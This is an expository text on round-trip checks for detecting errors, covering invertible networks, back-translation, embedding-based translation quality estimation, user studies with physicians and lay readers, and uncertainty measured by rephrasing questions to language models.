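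### A round trip that always closes

That correction depends on the backward model having learned its rate from real data. Some networks are exactly invertible, so the backward calculation undoes the forward one by algebra. Such a network would make the check uninformative, as Scheinker notes, just as reversible registration methods do. For example, if a quantity triples at each step but the network has learned to double it, the backward calculation halves the prediction and recovers the starting value, so the check misses the error.

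| | Forward from 5 | Step back | Discrepancy | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse (halves) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Separately learned (divides by 3) | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5 |

The exact inverse returns to 5 no matter how wrong the forecast is. The limit on the error still holds, but C is always zero, so only δ carries information about the error. Starting from the true value of 15, the exact inverse returns 7.5, which misses the start by 2.5. Computing this miss requires the true final state, which the user doesn't have.

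Scheinker's model avoids exact inversion because it learns each direction from examples. But the two directions are not fully independent. They share one set of weights and the same training simulations, so their errors can still cancel. Scheinker also suggests using invertible networks to guarantee a value of μ. That could work only if the backward network were invertible in its own right rather than simply the inverse of the forward one.

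## Translation and language models: translating back and rephrasing the question

A simulator's output is numerical, so a program can measure how far a round trip ends from where it began. In translation, a round trip ends in a sentence, and two sentences can share hardly any words and still mean the same thing, so the check also needs a person or a program to compare meanings.

Round-trip translation means translating a text into another language and then back. People often use it to check a translation into a language they can't read. For example, an English speaker who needs a notice in Spanish can have a program translate it into Spanish and back, then compare the two English texts. The returned text is called the back-translation.

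### Bad translations that return intact

A comparison of the two English texts can mislead in both directions, as Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, showed with a free online translator.

| Original | Translation | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| tit for tat | melharuco para o tat (meaningless Portuguese) | tit for tat |
| Select this link to look at our home page. | acceptable Italian, with one possible gender error | Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page. |

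The program translated "tit for tat" word by word, apparently taking "tit" for the bird, and left "tat" in English. Translating back reversed both steps and restored the original phrase. Errors can cancel in the same way when a program matches two images. With the Italian sentence, nearly all the damage happened in translating back, so a cautious user would have rejected a usable translation.

### Why shared words are a poor measure

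Somers then tested whether round trips at least reflect translation quality on average. He translated four texts of about 100 sentences each with five online translators, then translated the results back. He scored each forward translation against a human translation and each back-translation against the original. His main score was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share.

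Over the 20 pairs, the correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.04. For two of the four texts, the translator with the best forward score came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

Somers attributes this to the programs of the time, which translated a sentence word by word when they couldn't analyse it. Translating it back then recovered many of the original words. One sentence about access to environmental information in Russia came back as nonsense, but about two thirds of its words survived and it scored a respectable 0.59.

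His conclusion that round-trip translation was good for "absolutely nothing" is too strong for his own data, because a second measure of shared words, the F-score, gave a correlation of 0.61. He also acknowledged that human raters might have reached a different result, since both scores increase with matching words even when the sentence makes no sense.

Word overlap also penalises good translations that come back in different words. In one example from Moon, Cho and Park (2020), *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, an English sentence came back with "will not" in place of "won't" and "immediately" in place of "instantly". The meaning was intact, but the sentence ranked 1,947th of 1,997 by word overlap.

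### Comparing meanings with embeddings

Moon and colleagues replaced word overlap with sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine similarity,

A · B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

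Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, illustrate the difference between word counts and embeddings with "the phone is broken" and "this iphone is smashed". Counting the words phone, broken, iphone and smashed gives the lists (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which have a similarity of zero. With embeddings, the similarity is 0.505. Embeddings also moved the student sentence up to about 1,000th place, the middle of the ranking.

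### Ranking systems and ranking sentences

Moon and colleagues tested the method on translations that research groups had submitted to a 2019 competition and that human raters had scored. For English to German, they averaged the round-trip scores of each of 22 systems over the whole test set and compared the averages with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.951 when the round-trip scores were computed with embeddings and 0.797 when they were computed with BLEU.

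Someone with a single translated sentence needs a different test. Here the raters had compared translations of the same sentence by different systems, and the score is

(pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

For English to German, the embedding method scored 0.194, which means it picked the better translation in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The table gives averages over eight languages for translation from English and seven for translation into English. YiSi-2 compares the embeddings of the original and the translation directly, without translating back. The last row uses a human translation, which a user in this situation doesn't have.

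| Method | Whole systems, from English | Whole systems, into English | Single sentences, from English | Single sentences, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip, BLEU | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Round trip, embeddings | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| BLEU against a human translation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Averaging explains why the same signal can rank systems well and sentences badly. Suppose that the quality of the systems varies with a standard deviation of 1, and that each sentence's round-trip score adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between score and quality for one sentence is then

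1 / √(1 + 100) ≈ 0.10

Averaging over 2,000 sentences reduces the noise variance from 100 to 100 / 2,000, or 0.05, which raises the correlation to 1 / √1.05, or about 0.98. This works only if the noise is independent. If one translator regularly copied difficult phrases unchanged, it would gain an advantage on all of them, and averaging would not remove it.

A high correlation over systems can also depend on a few very bad ones. When Moon and colleagues compared only the best systems, the correlations for most language pairs fell towards zero or below, though English to German was one of the exceptions.

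Crone and colleagues studied only single sentences, using 7,000 English sentences from Wikipedia with German translations and human ratings. Measures of word overlap had a correlation of 0.05 to 0.08 with the ratings, and embeddings had one of 0.07 to 0.11. For English to Chinese, the correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.19 for a baseline model that the organisers of a 2020 competition trained.

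They found several reasons for the weak German results. Sometimes the translator had copied the English sentence unchanged, so the back-translation matched the original perfectly. This happened mostly with titles and names, which a translator may be right to leave alone. Grammatical errors were also a problem, because German has several words for "the", and a wrong one disappears when the sentence is translated back into English, much as an invented detail can disappear when a program blurs a restored photograph again.

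Some of the human ratings were also doubtful. Raters gave an average of 87 out of 100 to a German sentence that only repeated the name "Wakan Tanka", though the original was about religious beliefs before 1890. Such noise lowers the correlation for any signal, so 0.11 probably understates somewhat how well the method works, but the noise is unlikely to hide a strong signal.

### Models trained on human ratings

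In machine translation, the learned error predictors are quality-estimation models, which predict the score a human rater would give from the original and the translation. They do not require translating the output back into the source language, but training them requires many rated translations.

Researchers compare these models at an annual competition. For the 2025 round, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues adapted Google's open language model Gemma 3 in two ways (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). MetricX-25 predicts a quality score, and they report that it clearly outperforms its predecessor. GemSpanEval lists individual errors with their type and severity, and is about as good as xCOMET, an established model for marking errors. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites the organisers' report on that round, which is subtitled "Linguistic diversity is challenging and references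 still help". So even current models do better with a human translation to compare against.

A model with a good overall score can still miss a small but dangerous error. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) describes a 2021 competition on detecting critical errors, such as a missing "not" or a wrong number. The best English-to-German entry reached a Matthews correlation of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models have since improved, but the distinction between general quality and critical errors also matters in studies of users.

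### Physicians and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients instructions that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. The 28 instructions were sentences from real emergency-department notes. Each physician first decided without help. For the second round, 35 saw a back-translation and 30 saw a verdict from COMET-QE, a quality-estimation model.

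The three possible verdicts were that the translation was consistent with the original, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it. The researchers set the cutoffs using 125 sentences that a bilingual physician had judged, in effect fitting a small calibrator. The table gives the share of correct decisions for four harmful translations.

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimation |
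|---|---|---|---|
| Doses of two antibiotics | high | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee." | high | 91% | 37% |
| Restarting seizure medication | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | moderate | 80% | 23% |

The model had placed both high-risk translations in the middle category, so the physicians read that an antibiotic instruction kept "most of the meaning". That label is of little use to a physician when the missing part might be a dose or a drug name. A back-translation at least shows which part has changed.

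Across all 28 sentences, however, quality estimation helped more than back-translation. Mehandru and colleagues weighted each decision by the physician's confidence, so a correct decision at confidence 4 out of 5 adds 0.8 and a wrong one subtracts 0.8. The average score, apparently on a scale up to 100, rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

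Mehandru and colleagues conclude that the two aids complement each other, but back-translation may only have made physicians more cautious. The group that used it did better on the bad translations and worse on the good ones, and its overall score hardly changed. The same thing would happen if clumsy English made physicians reject more translations, whether good or bad. A physician who rejected all 28 sentences would catch every dangerous error. Separating these explanations would require comparing the two groups at the same rate of false alarms. The extra caution may still be worthwhile in an emergency department.

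### Confidence without better translations

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, studied 52 people writing in a language they didn't know. Back-translation made them more confident in the result, but the translations were no better by objective measures. This is consistent with the study of physicians, who only had to accept or reject a sentence. Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of the final text, and spotting a problem doesn't tell a writer how to get a better translation.

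In a larger and more recent comparison, back-translation did improve decisions. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers whether Spanish versions of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass to a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations needed correction. Participants decided first alone, then with one of four aids. The "harmful changes" column gives the share of cases where a participant abandoned a correct decision after seeing the aid.

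| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors from xCOMET | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Back-translation improved most on deciding alone, by 18.7% (apparently relative to the starting accuracy), while the highlights didn't help significantly. This is weak evidence against trained quality estimation, because the highlights marked words in the Spanish text, which the participants couldn't read. Even a perfect model might have helped them little.

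The test also favored back-translation. Ki and colleagues made the faulty sentences by altering good human translations, and used Google Translate to turn them back into English. Because Google Translate hadn't made the errors, it wasn't particularly likely to cancel them, whereas a system that checks its own translations may repeat its mistakes in reverse and so hide them.

### Training the back-translator on the manuals it checks

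Moon and colleagues noticed that a back-translator can hide errors in a translation by correcting them. If a translation shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", a back-translator trained on similar news may restore the full name. Oksanen measured how serious this problem can be in operator manuals for farm machinery, where a manufacturer may want one English-speaking expert to check translations into twenty or more languages.

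Oksanen used EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open language model, in two roles. As a back-translator, it put each translation back into English. As a checker, a learned error predictor, it took the English and the translation together as input and flagged any difference. He trained both versions on ten manuals and tested them on two others from the same manufacturer, in 24 languages. The test set had 5,332 planted errors. He trained the checker on other planted errors, so it needed no human ratings.

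| Planted error | Back-translator, before training | Back-translator, after | Checker, before training | Checker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% | 26% | 85% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% | 15% | 62% |
| Opposite word | 70% | 60% | 17% | 93% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% | 20% | 96% |
| Removed "not" | 85% | 66% | 28% | 98% |
| All of these | 87% | 67% | 22% | 90% |
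| Alerts on unaltered text | 24% | 17% | 19% | 3% |

Training improved the back-translator's standard translation scores but made it worse at exposing errors. Its score on COMET, a widely used metric, rose from 80.0 to 84.9. A manufacturer who chose a back-translator by such scores would have picked the one that exposed fewer errors.

In one case, the planted error changed "must" to "should" in an Estonian instruction to collect used oil. The trained back-translator still returned "must", matching the English manual. In 40% of the relevant training pairs, the English had an obligation such as "must" where a faithful back-translation of the other language would not, often only for reasons of style. The model could therefore learn to produce "must" for manuals regardless of the translation's wording. It gave the same output for inputs that the check needs to distinguish, like a simulator's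 backward model that returns to the usual starting state from almost anywhere.

Memorised sentences explain part of the effect. The trained back-translator hid 71% to 73% of weakened obligations in passages close to the training text and 37% to 49% in new passages. The untrained one hid only 3% in new passages, so general habits of the genre must also contribute. Oksanen read a small sample himself and could see the weakened obligation in all nine back-translations from the untrained model and in none of the nine from the trained one.

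The fairest comparison for choosing a method is between the untrained back-translator and the trained checker, which caught 87% and 90% of the planted errors respectively. The checker raised far fewer alerts on unaltered text. The 87% is also a generous estimate, because the test replaced the human reader with a program that knew which words to look for.

The checker learned to detect the kinds of changes in its training data better than it learned to compare numbers in general. It caught most numbers that were ten times too large, but only 4% to 55% of those ten times too small, depending on the training run. It never detected a change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N", a unit of force. A simple rule that compares numbers and units caught every planted change of this kind, but it also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator.

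On real translations, the checker's alerts were mostly wrong. It flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages, and when Oksanen read them, 19 meant the same as the English. Ten of these false alerts came from the ordinary Finnish word "tulee", which the checker treated as meaning "should". A 90% detection rate on planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how many alerts will be worth a translator's time.

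### Rephrasing the question

The best aid in Ki and colleagues' study was a table that put the same questions to the original text and its back-translation, so that users could compare the answers. With a language model that answers questions directly, a user can instead keep the content fixed and reword the question. This is test-time augmentation for text, with rewordings in place of the mirror images and small rotations used for photographs. Two proposals from 2024, *SPUQ* and *Just rephrase it!*, measure confidence by the agreement between answers to such rewordings.

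A person or a program writes several versions of the question, and the model answers each one. Another program then groups the answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer. The entropy of the distribution formed by each group's share of the answers measures the disagreement.

A simpler alternative to rephrasing is repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question in the same words several times. The answers can vary because most language models choose their words partly at random. As with the altered scans, the total entropy is the average entropy within each wording plus the disagreement between wordings. Repeated sampling measures the entropy within one wording, but detecting disagreement between wordings requires rephrasing.

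Here are three invented outcomes for a question about the capital of Australia, with two wordings and four answers to each.

| First wording | Second wording | Total | Within wordings | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra × 4 | Sydney × 4 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Canberra × 2, Sydney × 2 | Canberra × 2, Sydney × 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Sydney × 4 | Sydney × 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, anyone who repeated a single wording would get the same answer every time, and half of them would trust the wrong answer. In the second row, repeating the question is enough to reveal the uncertainty, and rewording it adds nothing. In the third row, the model has learned a common misconception and gives the same wrong answer to every wording, so neither method can detect the error.

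The probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer is a signal that takes less computation, if the provider reveals it. It resembles the maximum softmax probability of an image classifier, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the model assigns 45% to "Canberra", 45% to "It's Canberra" and 10% to "Sydney", its top answer looks doubtful although 90% of the probability supports the same city. Grouping answers by meaning and adding up their probabilities corrects this.

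The learned error predictor for this task is a trained probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activity and learns from labelled examples whether an answer is likely to be right. In principle it could recognise the kind of question in the third row if its labelled examples include similar misconceptions. But it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only as an online service usually don't give. Rewording works with any model that accepts a question, but the model has to generate one or more extra answers for each wording.

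### What can go wrong with rewordings

Grouping answers by meaning is hard, as the translation studies illustrate. Oksanen also tried a judge model called Clef, which decided whether a back-translation meant the same as the English. It treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent, and on weakened obligations it agreed with his own reading only 44% of the time. Clef's judgments did not reveal the harm from training the back-translator. A program that grouped a language model's answers this way would count "you must stop taking it" and "you should stop taking it" as agreeing.

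Moon and colleagues tested similarity measures on pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words in a different order. Some pairs had the same meaning and others did not. On pairs from Wikipedia, the best embedding measure had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.718, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.639 for sentence-level BLEU. On pairs of questions, the best embedding measure reached only 0.545. Embeddings are the better choice, but they still confuse many sentences that differ in who did what.

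Rewording a question can also change its correct answer. "How many people live in Paris?" and "What is the population of the Paris area?" have different correct answers, so a model that answers both correctly would look unreliable. The same problem arises when a crop cuts the palace out of a photograph and leaves the dome.

A harmless change of prompt can shift most of a model's answers in the same direction. Before training, Oksanen's checker raised alerts on 19% of unaltered passages when the prompt contained only instructions, and on 99% when he added three worked examples. Disagreement between these two prompts would have flagged most of the passages, and it would have reflected the model's reaction to the examples much more than the difficulty of any passage. Anyone who wants to use disagreement between rewordings as a warning should therefore first test the rewordings on questions with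 known answers, and drop any that shift the answers in one direction overall.
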